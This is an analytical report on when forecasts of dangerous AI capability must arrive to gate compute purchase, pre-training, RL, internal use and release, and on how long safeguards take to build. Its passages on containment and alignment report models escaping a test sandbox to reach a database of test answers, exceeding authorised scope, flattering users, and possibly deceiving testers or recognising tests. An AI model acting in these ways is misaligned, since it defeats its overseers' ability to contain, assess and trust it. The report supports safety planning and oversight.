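# Decision points and lead times for gating frontier AI on capability forecasts

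## How a frontier model is made, and where a forecast could stop it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, each over many months and on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that can find security holes for a network's owner can also find them for an attacker. Since 2023, developers have responded with written safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published one. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have extra safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as protection against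 theft of the model, filters against misuse, monitoring, or alignment training, which makes the model behave as its developer intends. Eight of the policies also contain conditions for halting development.

A halting condition creates a gate, a decision point at which work stops unless the project meets a stated condition. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer who discovers a danger only when it arises can do little except stop. A forecast could give the developer time to build the safeguard first. How early the forecast has to come depends on the order and length of the stages in a model's development.

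### The stages from chips to release

Chips and data centres come first, because a developer has to order both well before using them. Meanwhile, researchers run small experiments to work out how to train the large model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account, since the team published its training logs and intermediate versions along with six finished models. The largest has 375 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights). Pre-training would use most of the computing power, so the team settled its key choices beforehand at small scale. It fitted a rule for learning rates, meaning how far each training step adjusts the weights, across several model sizes. It also chose its mixture of training data by predicting the test scores the mixture would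 give at full size. Developers therefore already make forecasts, though the K2 Team was forecasting quality here, not danger.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the model working through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio and learning to predict them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A comment by someone at Epoch under the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* says large runs take up to 90 days, and gives Meta's Llama 3 of 2024 as the example. Growth of 1.4-fold a year from 90 days in mid-2024 would bring large runs to about seven months at the end of 2026, but this extrapolates two and a half years from one data point.

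Epoch also expects the growth in run length to stop at around nine months, which would limit how much time a training run can give a developer. A run largely commits its developer to the chips and methods available when it starts, and both keep improving, so beyond some length it would be better to wait and start later. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date $T$, starts the run at time $s$, and the value of a day's computing grows at a continuous rate $g$ per year. The run then accumulates computing worth $e^{gs}(T-s)$, which is largest when $T-s=1/g$. Epoch's median estimates are that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computing a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold. So $g=\ln(3\times1.35)\approx1.40$, and $1/g$ is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median for the longest sensible run (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On its trend line,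 frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

During a training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that it can test. The K2 Team published 68 checkpoints for its largest model, covering every stage of training. After pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the team continued with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including records of AI agents at work.

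Post-training comes next, and its central part at the frontier is reinforcement learning (RL). The developer sets the model tasks, often ones that involve tools such as a search engine or a code environment, and rewards it for completing them. The K2 Team ran RL separately in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, then merged the five resulting models into one in a few minutes. Post-training took 13.3 days in total, with 4.7 days of RL and 8.6 of fine-tuning on worked examples. The calendar time was probably longer, because these figures leave out the gaps for preparing data and queueing for machines. The 4.7 days also count only the longest chain, since the five domains ran in parallel. Companies with larger models and larger RL budgets very likely take longer.

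RL need not be a single stage either, so a project can reach the "start of RL" more than once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its R1 model by fine-tuning on a small set of worked examples, running large-scale RL, fine-tuning on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then running RL again.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems begin to use the model, before or without any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now keeps its frontier models off the live internet during training. Once a model is in internal use, staff can give it wider internet access and access to the company's Slack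 messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of OpenAI's post.

Testing takes much less time than training. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of big developers. It reports that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. For models near a threshold, tests of whether the model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the findings call for outside experts. Outside bodies also test models. In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described audits with AI safety groups in the US and the UK, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

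Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement. Internal use and outside testing both have to fit into that interval. Release can also happen in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day and planned to extend it to paying users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The stages overlap. The Frontier Model Forum says that when early signs point to low risk, developers may begin limited deployments while their own tests continue. Developers also use one model internally in research for the next. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A gate on a model's internal use therefore also slows early work on its successor.

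### Five gates

A forecast could change a developer's mind at five points on this timeline. What the developer can test differs at each of them.

| Gate | Where it falls | What the developer can test by then |
|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | Before anyone has settled the model's design | Earlier models |
| Starting pre-training | Month 0 | Earlier models and small research runs |
| Continuing a run | Any checkpoint in pre-training or RL | The checkpoint, without the abilities that later training will add |
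| Internal use | When staff and internal systems start to rely on the model | A nearly finished model |
| Public release | Often weeks or months after training ends | The finished model and its safeguards |

Developers delayed or paused work at four of the five decision points at least once in 2026. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve alignment and the protection of its weights, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks in the summer on the models it meant to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model and the launch of some other models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

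The four cases differ in what prompted them. OpenAI paused RL after its models broke into another company's systems and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might cross OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. Amodei said that neither an incident nor credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's postponement. Only Anthropic's decision concerned a model that did not yet exist, so it was the only one that tests of the model itself could not have informed.

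### Forecasts and evaluations

To evaluate a model, the developer gives it tasks, scores the results and compares them with a threshold. Before a model exists, a forecaster has to infer its abilities from earlier models, small runs and the planned amount of computing. As a project advances, developers can test more of the model's abilities directly, so the evidence shifts from forecasts towards evaluations.

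Developers already do some forecasting of danger. The Frontier Model Forum describes teams that review planned training runs and identify those likely to bring a large jump in ability. They consider planned compute, improvements in architecture or algorithms, and whether the company intends the model as a major launch. If a team expects a large jump, it may work through the possible threats before training and recommend more safeguards, closer monitoring or changes to the training data. These forecasts are coarse because they identify which runs deserve attention without predicting what the resulting models will be able to do.

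Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text (lower is better), is fairly predictable. Four K2-Horizon models, which differ in size by nearly a factor of ten, followed nearly identical error curves once the K2 Team had normalised them. Forecasts are harder to improve beyond this because it is much harder to predict which abilities a model will have at a given error. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has published his company's figures, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his view that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

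Evaluations of unfinished models are also partly forecasts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark result from an early-stage model may not be informative before fine-tuning, and a developer who tests a checkpoint halfway through pre-training still has to estimate what RL will add. This forecast has a better basis, though, because it starts from the model in question.

The main drawback of waiting for an evaluation is that work on safeguards starts only after the test finds a dangerous ability. The test may take two weeks, but building the safeguards takes months.

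### How much warning a gate needs

Three quantities settle how early a forecast must arrive. Preparation time ($P$) is the number of months it takes to decide on, build and check a safeguard. The exposure date ($E$) is the first date on which a model with the capability could do the harm in question if the safeguard were missing. $G$ is the date of the gate. The warning needed ($W$) is how long before the gate the forecast must arrive, and it is the preparation time minus the time between the gate and the exposure date, but never less than zero:

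$$W=\max(0,\;P-(E-G))$$

Suppose a developer plans to start pre-training in month 0 and tool-using RL in month 3 (all figures here are invented). The hazard is that the model will break out of its test environment and attack other computers. It can do this only once it has tools, so the exposure date is month 3. The safeguard, a hardened environment with monitoring, takes 5 months to put in place. The gate at the start of pre-training is only 3 months before exposure, so the developer needs 2 months of warning before the gate, and the forecast has to arrive by month −2.

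If it arrives only in month 0, the start must wait 2 months. Alternatively, the developer could start on time and hold the finished pre-trained model back from RL between months 3 and 5. RL begins in month 5 either way. But a commitment to hold at month 3 is harder to keep, because the developer has already paid for pre-training, rivals are advancing, and a promising model is sitting idle. Holding the model also leaves two more months in which someone could steal it.

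Without a forecast, the developer would rely on testing. Suppose it tests a checkpoint in month 2 and gets the result two weeks later. The safeguard is then ready in month 7.5, and RL starts four and a half months late. A forecast in month 0 would have shortened that delay by two and a half months, and a forecast in month −2 would have prevented it.

When the warning needed is above zero, the latest useful date for the forecast is $G-W$, which simplifies to $E-P$ and so does not depend on the gate. Attaching the same forecast to the start of RL instead of the start of pre-training would raise the warning needed from 2 months to 5, but the deadline would still be month −2. The gate also does not affect the minimum forecast horizon, which is the shortest usable time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast about the exposure date needs a horizon at least as long as the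 preparation time, here 5 months.

$E-P$ also determines when an evaluation can replace the forecast. If it falls after the first informative checkpoint, with a couple of weeks to spare for testing, the developer can test the model instead. If it falls earlier, the developer needs a forecast, and if it falls before month 0, the model has no checkpoints yet. If pre-training lasts at most nine months, which is Epoch's ceiling on run length, then a safeguard that takes a year and must be ready when RL begins always requires a forecast before the run starts.

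A developer can also avoid this calculation by building safeguards in advance for the whole range of likely results, though some of those safeguards then turn out to be unnecessary. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers do this. The calculation treats every date as known, and uncertainty about any of them moves the deadline earlier.

### Why exposure dates differ by hazard

Theft of the weights becomes a hazard as soon as a capable checkpoint exists, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or filters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, abilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries matter even before deployment, because such adversaries might steal the weights during training. Even an unfinished checkpoint is a risk. If post-training a 375-billion-parameter model takes about two weeks of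 running time, a well-resourced thief could plausibly do the post-training without the developer. It therefore made sense for Anthropic to work on weight protection before pre-training.

A model can take harmful actions itself once it starts using tools, and for some models that first happens during a test. In July 2026, Transformer reports, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. The models escaped the isolated environment and broke into a database that held the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Containment therefore has to be ready before the first serious test with tools, and the warning that it is needed has to come earlier than any such test. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL and evaluations that involve tools in models at least as capable as Sol, according to Help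 Net Security.

Internal deployment adds its own hazards. An employee with access to an unrestricted version of the model could misuse it. A model that writes code for its developer's experiments could distort the results, for example by hiding inconvenient ones. Transformer raises this possibility but does not claim that it has happened.

The risk of misuse by the general public arises last. People with few resources can generally do serious harm with a model only once it is widely available, so the Frontier Model Forum considers it acceptable to address that risk closer to release. A staged release can also push back the exposure date for this hazard, since most people get the model later.

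Extending the earlier example shows how much the dates matter. The first capable checkpoint exists in month 2, tool-using RL begins in month 3, internal use in month 5 and public release in month 7. Every safeguard takes 5 months, an unrealistic assumption that simplifies the comparison.

| Hazard | Exposure date | Latest date to learn of it | Warning needed before the start of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
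| Theft of the weights | Month 2 | Month −3 | 3 months |
| Harmful actions by the model | Month 3 | Month −2 | 2 months |
| Misuse or sabotage in internal use | Month 5 | Month 0 | None |
| Public misuse | Month 7 | Month 2 | None |

For public misuse, the developer can wait until month 2 and test the first capable checkpoint, so an evaluation is just about sufficient. For theft and harmful actions, it needs a forecast before the project begins. Internal use is the borderline case because the developer has to know by the day pre-training starts, when it has no part of the new model to test.

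Deception fits none of these rows well. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model able to deceive its testers could undermine the assessments. The exposure date for that ability is the date of the first evaluation the developer means to rely on, but an evaluation is a poor way to detect it.

The exposure date can also depend on how strong an ability is. Under the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, while one with a "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not the company ever plans to deploy it. A forecaster who expects dangerous cyber abilities but rates them High instead of Critical will therefore place the exposure date months too late. OpenAI had a version of this problem with Astra. Training and testing were already under way on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that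 the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security reported that, as of 19 August, a significant number of workloads were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure environments.

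## How long safeguards take to build

How much warning a gate needs depends on how long its safeguards take to build, which developers seldom publish. For some safeguards, they do publish the dates on which they defined a standard and met it, and the interval between those dates is a rough measure of build time. The interval will be too long if the company started late, and too short if it announced the safeguard while it still had gaps. Nobody has finished the most demanding safeguards, so only estimates exist for those.

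### Protecting the weights against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

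| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic measures such as multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Industry best practice throughout; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for the weights; staff reach them only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
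| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; formally verified hardware; eight independent layers |

A limit on outgoing data gives the security team more time to notice a theft of model weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. A thief could copy one terabyte in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but would need 93 days if the hardware let out only one megabit a second. Ordinary work also sends data out, so the developer has to learn what leaves its systems before it can lower the limit. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. It wrote that they had forced it to understand how data flowed out of its internal systems, and that it expected to reach a low enough limit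 only over time. RAND's experts disagreed about the idea, and some thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Most developers are probably near the middle of the scale. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The task force is a non-profit group of specialists from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the companies broadly at SL3. If both are right, the step from SL2 to SL3 took about a year. However, neither estimate rests on a published audit. The commentary also describes a breach, reported in April 2026, in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, so the time taken to reach SL3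 is a poor guide to how long higher levels will take.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that some of the work might take years. Later estimates are more specific. In May 2025, Thiergart aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, by mid-2028. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States was still years away from protecting AI systems against hostile states. His essay, published by the think tank IFP, proposes a government-led sprint of two to three years. The most recent estimate is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft that the Task Force issued in March 2026. Its target is 2028 or 2029, which was then 22 to 45 months away.

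Ten months after Thiergart's talk, the target date was no closer, and it may have slipped by a year or more. All three estimates come from a small circle of people who want the work to happen, and all three assume that it starts at once, so they are more likely to be too short than too long. RAND's experts also disagreed about what level of security would be enough. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

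Thiergart and colleagues also set a much shorter target for developers that have completed the slow work. These developers should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In the earlier example, the first capable checkpoint existed in month 2, so with six months of preparation, a forecast that the model will need SL5 has to arrive four months before pre-training starts. If the slow work has not begun and takes three years, the forecast has to arrive 34 months before pre-training starts and would have to cover several generations of models.

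### What has to go into the chip and the building

Some safeguards take a long time to build because much of the work is physical. SL5 needs AI chips that can prove their identity, block the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to other chips and resist tampering. Chip designers have to include these features before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues expect the features to take years to develop, and note that a customer who approaches the manufacturer after the design phase can no longer influence the design. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips can isolate their memory, but the isolation depends on the host computer's main processor, and commercial manufacturers do not try to defend against physical attack.

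A developer can sometimes work around a missing chip feature. On today's chips, for example, an attacker could combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out. The developer could prevent this without the manufacturer's help by allowing only programs it has verified, both individually and in combination, but the engineering would be more complicated.

The building must have no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling, and no windows except where safety codes require them. It needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning because an eavesdropper can learn about a computation from its radio emissions or from fluctuations on the power line. Thiergart and colleagues want the shielding designed into the construction as far as possible. The racks that hold the weights need additional shields that cut emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

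The draft standard also affects site planning. It requires each secure area that holds weights to sit inside a single facility, and large transfers between these areas to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that operators are building data centres at an unprecedented rate. Each one built without these features will be harder to convert.

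Other parts of SL5 do not depend on construction. A developer can require two people to authorise any operation on the weights, restrict the software that runs near them, and vet its staff, though vetting is also slow. Thiergart considers the US government's clearance process too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign engineers, so the industry would have to develop its own. Her Task Force has proposed a process but doubts that private vetting is enough.

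A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that operators could build such centres to SL5 today with proven technology if they accepted limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Nevo had earlier suggested building pilot sites of this kind for emergencies in which a model is found to need protection only after training. These sites would reduce the effect of a missed forecast, but they would not protect the checkpoints created during training, because the training cluster is somewhere else.

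### Filters against misuse

The best-documented record comes from Anthropic, which sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic published the first version of the policy that defines these levels in September 2023 (on the 18th, according to RAND). *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported the company's announcement that it had activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 20 months after the policy was published.

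In that time the company built two groups of measures. The first, as Anthropic describes it, guards against thieves who do not work for a state, and includes limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The second guards the model in use. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, check conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of harmful information. More powerful classifiers then search for attempts that got past the first check. Anthropic says its main worry is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a forbidden field. The company also had to decide who qualifies for access without the filters, which is available to some users with a legitimate need.

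The 20 months include more than engineering. Counting from October 2024, when Anthropic revised the policy, gives only seven months, but by then the company had had a standard to work towards for a year. Anthropic activated the safeguards before it had established that Opus 4 needed them, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It expected its first implementation to have faults, so 20 months was the time it took to reach a first version.

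OpenAI's record is similar. RAND dates the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to 18 December 2023, and OpenAI first applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to a release 19 months later, with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The two companies' similar intervals only partly reflect how long safeguards take to build, because each company activated its safeguards when a model first seemed to need them. The intervals also depend on how quickly the models improved, and a company in a hurry might have finished sooner. Google DeepMind's record is less useful for comparison because, as Nevo points out, its early 2025 plan for a model with similar biological abilities called only for SL2 security.

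Testing a filter takes months by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a test in which outsiders attacked a prototype of Anthropic's filter for about two months. Anthropic later took seven and a half months to complete a goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", which means having its own staff attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. According to its *Previous goals*, the company set the goal on 19 February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, and completed it on 6 October 2026.

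Deciding what to build also takes time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by 2 April 2026 the company had chosen and begun two ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how new data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. If it set these goals in February, along with the red-teaming goal, choosing the projects and writing the report took about six weeks. Decisions take longer when a company will not act alone. Anthropic now separates the plans it will carry out regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but cannot commit to on its own.

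### Correcting a bad tendency

The hardest duration to estimate is the time a developer needs to correct a model that misbehaves of its own accord, for example by ignoring limits on what it may do. There are few records, and most describe how long a developer waited or planned to wait. Anthropic allowed six weeks before its next pre-training run for work on alignment and weight protection. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

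OpenAI's quickest known fix was to restore an earlier version of a model. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them. OpenAI began rolling back to the previous version three days after the release. This fix requires an earlier version that behaves well, and the developer loses whatever the new version did better.

To make a real correction, the developer has to at least find the cause, retrain the model and test the result. If the cause lies in post-training and the developer finds it quickly, one attempt takes roughly a month, assuming that retraining takes about as long as the K2 Team's post-training and testing takes as long as the Frontier Model Forum's upper figure. If the cause lies in pre-training, repeating pre-training adds three months or more.

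The total time is hard to predict because nobody knows how many attempts a correction will need. Suppose each attempt takes one month and has an independent chance $p$ of success. The average time is then $1/p$ months. With $p=0.5$ the average is two months, but a developer who wants to be 90% sure of finishing has to allow four. With $p=0.2$ the average is five months and the 90% allowance is eleven. A developer facing a new kind of misbehaviour has little basis for choosing between these two values of $p$, although the 90% allowance is almost three times as long for the second.

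Test results can also be misleading. A red-teamer can tell that a filter has failed by getting the forbidden answer. But a model that stops misbehaving in tests may have lost the tendency, or it may have learned to recognize tests. The developer may then count a failed attempt to remove the tendency as a success.

It is safer to plan around a completion date for containment and monitoring than for alignment, which may overrun. Containment still takes time, as OpenAI found when it had to move its research workloads to more secure environments in August 2026. Thiergart expects containment only to buy time, because she thinks no system could hold an AI far more capable than humans indefinitely.

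### Defences outside the developer

Some safeguards depend on people other than the AI developer. If a model can find security holes in widely used software, the makers of the software have to write patches and the users have to install them. RAND's catalogue of past attacks shows that this can take months or years. Microsoft needed months to properly repair a flaw called ProxyNotShell, while attackers were exploiting it on a large scale. A full remedy for BREACH, an attack on encrypted web traffic, took years, partly because the fix made websites less efficient.

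Installing a patch can take even longer. The intruders who broke into the password manager LastPass started with a flaw whose patch had been available for more than two years. Between 2015 and 2018, the SamSam ransomware exploited flaws that researchers had identified by 2012. RAND chose these cases because the attacks succeeded, so they overstate the usual delay. But an attacker with a capable model can search for the organisations that are slowest to update, so those organisations' delays matter more than the average.

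Most patching has to wait until someone finds the flaw. A flaw that an attacker finds in secret currently tends to stay secret for years, and RAND cites an earlier study in which the median time before anyone else found it was five years. A capable model could help both attackers and defenders find flaws sooner, and a developer can favour the defenders by giving them the model first. The head start has to be long enough for writing and installing the patches, since attackers have exploited some flaws within days of a patch's release. Other preparations can begin now. Organisations can replace systems that no longer receive updates, and Nevo proposes that government agencies develop ways to rewrite insecure software without changing what it does.

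Biological defences have longer lead times. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) argues for setting thresholds in advance partly because addressing biological and cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time before deployment, but it gives no number. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took nearly eleven months, from January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, to December, when Britain authorised the vaccine. Even that speed relied on years of earlier research into related viruses and vaccine methods.

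Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that an attacker with a model's advice still needs laboratory access and dangerous materials, and that many of the protections at those points do not involve AI. The brief also quotes the definition behind Anthropic's threshold, which assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. Work on these outside protections may therefore be able to continue for some months after a model's release, whereas a filter must be ready at release. A developer would be unwise to rely on this extra time, because an attacker might need less than a year and would keep the model's instructions even if the developer withdrew the model.

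### Work that can start before the capability exists

A developer can shorten its preparation time by doing part of the work before anyone forecasts a danger, though how much it can do in advance varies by safeguard.

| Safeguard | Can start early | Needs a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Chips, buildings, vetting, network limits | Almost nothing |
| Misuse filters | Classifiers, training data, rules for exempt users | Final tests of whether the guarded model still gives serious help |
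| Containment | Isolated environments, monitoring software | Tests of whether the model can escape or evade the monitor |
| Alignment | Methods for detecting and correcting bad tendencies | Finding and correcting the tendencies of this model |
| Patching | Faster updates, replacement of old systems | Finding the particular flaws |
| Biological defences | Vaccine methods, control of materials | Little, unless the model makes a new kind of threat possible |

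A forecast can bring forward only the work in the middle column. If the work that needs the model takes $P_m$ months and the first capable checkpoint arrives at date $C$, the safeguard cannot be ready before $C+P_m$, however early the forecast came. In the earlier example, $C$ was month 2. If testing containment against the model takes two months, containment is ready in month 4, well before release but a month too late for RL. The developer then has to postpone RL or choose containment that works without such tests, such as cutting the training environment off from every outside network.

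Weight security takes the longest to prepare and depends least on the new model, so an early forecast is most useful there. A forecast is least useful for alignment, because the developer can use it to set aside time but cannot correct a tendency before the model has it.

### Whether AI will shorten these times

Most of the records above date from before AI systems wrote most of the code at companies like Anthropic, so they may be out of date. A developer with thousands of AI systems doing engineering work could build the next filter in weeks. Anthropic met its red-teaming goal nearly three months early, which is some evidence for this. But the target may have been generous, and the company's record does not show how much of the work AI did.

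The gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $k$ times faster, the preparation time becomes

$$P'=P\left(1-f+\frac{f}{k}\right)$$

The shares of work that AI could speed up are guesses here. If AI did 60% of the ASL-3 work five times faster, the project would take a little over ten months instead of 20. SL5 would take three years of preparation, and perhaps a fifth of that could be sped up as much. This would save only about six months, because AI software does not make concrete set faster or shorten a chip's path through the factory.

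Security rules also limit how much AI can help. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in the areas that hold the weights and requires all code to pass tests and be signed before it runs there. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models among the possible saboteurs. If a developer lets its model write the safeguards meant to contain that model, people have to review the result carefully, and they work no faster than before.

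Another problem with the objection is that AI also speeds up model development, which brings the exposure date closer. If AI cuts preparation in the earlier example from five months to four, and the time from gate to exposure from three months to two, the developer still needs two months of warning. AI also helps attackers, and Nevo expects defenders to adopt new tools more slowly because they have to evaluate and approve them first. A developer can reasonably assume shorter times than those on record for filters and monitoring software, but has little reason to do so for buildings, chips or vaccines.

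### Preparation times compared

In the table below, "record" means that the dates come from completed work, and "estimate" covers targets, expert judgements and calculations.

| Safeguard | Hazard | Months | Source | Record or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security, from about SL2 to SL3 | Theft by criminals and insiders | About 12 | Thiergart; *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Estimate, from two informal judgements |
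| Option to use SL5 | Theft by the most capable states | 22 to 45 | Thiergart and colleagues | Estimate (target) |
| Switching to SL5 once the option exists | Theft by the most capable states | 6 | Thiergart and colleagues | Estimate (target) |
| First ASL-3 filters and security | Public misuse; theft by non-state attackers | 20 | RAND; Crouse | Record |
| First OpenAI safeguards for High biological capability | Public misuse | 19 | RAND; OpenAI | Record |
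| Stronger internal red-teaming | Public misuse | 7.5 | Anthropic | Record |
| More secure environments for RL and testing | Harmful actions by the model | At least 0.5 | Help Net Security | Record of unfinished work |
| Return to an earlier model | Harmful actions by the model | About 0.1 | OpenAI | Record |
| Correction of a bad tendency | Harmful actions by the model | About 1 per attempt, number of attempts unknown | Calculated from K2 Team and Frontier Model Forum figures | Estimate |
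| Patches written and installed | Cyberattacks by the model or its users | Several, to more than 24 | RAND | Record of slow cases |
| New vaccine | Biological misuse | 11 | Covid-19 vaccine dates | Record |

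## Ordering chips and data centres

Buying compute is the earliest of the five gates. A developer that wants a new site for its next large run has to order it about two years before the run begins. Most safeguards take less time to prepare, so the developer can usually wait for better evidence before starting on them. The purchase still matters because it commits the most money and determines what kind of building will house the model weights.

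### From order to first training run

Lead time depends on how much computing power the developer wants. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| What the developer needs | Rough spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
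| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The estimates of construction time may already be too long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in late 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI's first Colossus site is still the fastest, at 122 days. SynMax, which sells construction data, finds that very large campuses no longer take longer to build than medium-sized ones. Giga Energy, which builds power systems for data centres, says that three years is not uncommon for a large project because transformers and switchgear arrive late. But it has an interest in making the usual route look slow, since it claims to energise sites itself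 in as little as six to eight months.

Shortages of memory and power can delay a project that already has money and land. Micron, one of three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, told investors in December 2025 that it had already agreed prices and volumes for all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026, so a new customer that month would have waited at least a year for supply from Micron. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that many data-centre operators now choose gas, partly because gas plants are fairly quick to build. But gas turbines are also scarce. In December 2025, GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had a backlog of orders and reservations that stretched into 2029.

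These lead times overlap, so adding them all together would overstate the wait. The slowest item determines when the site can open, and the developer then needs time to test the cluster:

$$L=\max(L_{\text{chips}},\,L_{\text{site}},\,L_{\text{power}})+L_{\text{testing}}$$

Suppose construction takes 20 months, power 18 and chips 12 (because of the memory shortage), all in parallel, followed by 2 months of testing. Pre-training can then start 22 months after the order, or 32 months if power takes 30. About five of the 20 construction months come after the roof is on, since Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

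With pre-training in month 0, the developer must commit to the site in month −22 but can wait until month −14 to order the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for chips and other computing hardware. The developer can therefore postpone about two-thirds of the spending by eight months, provided that suppliers will still take the order.

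### Which costs count in a decision to stop

If a developer learns of a danger partway through such a project, it will have paid some of the money and will owe more under signed contracts. It can recover part of this cost by using the hardware to serve customers with existing models or to run smaller experiments, and it may be able to sell some of the hardware.

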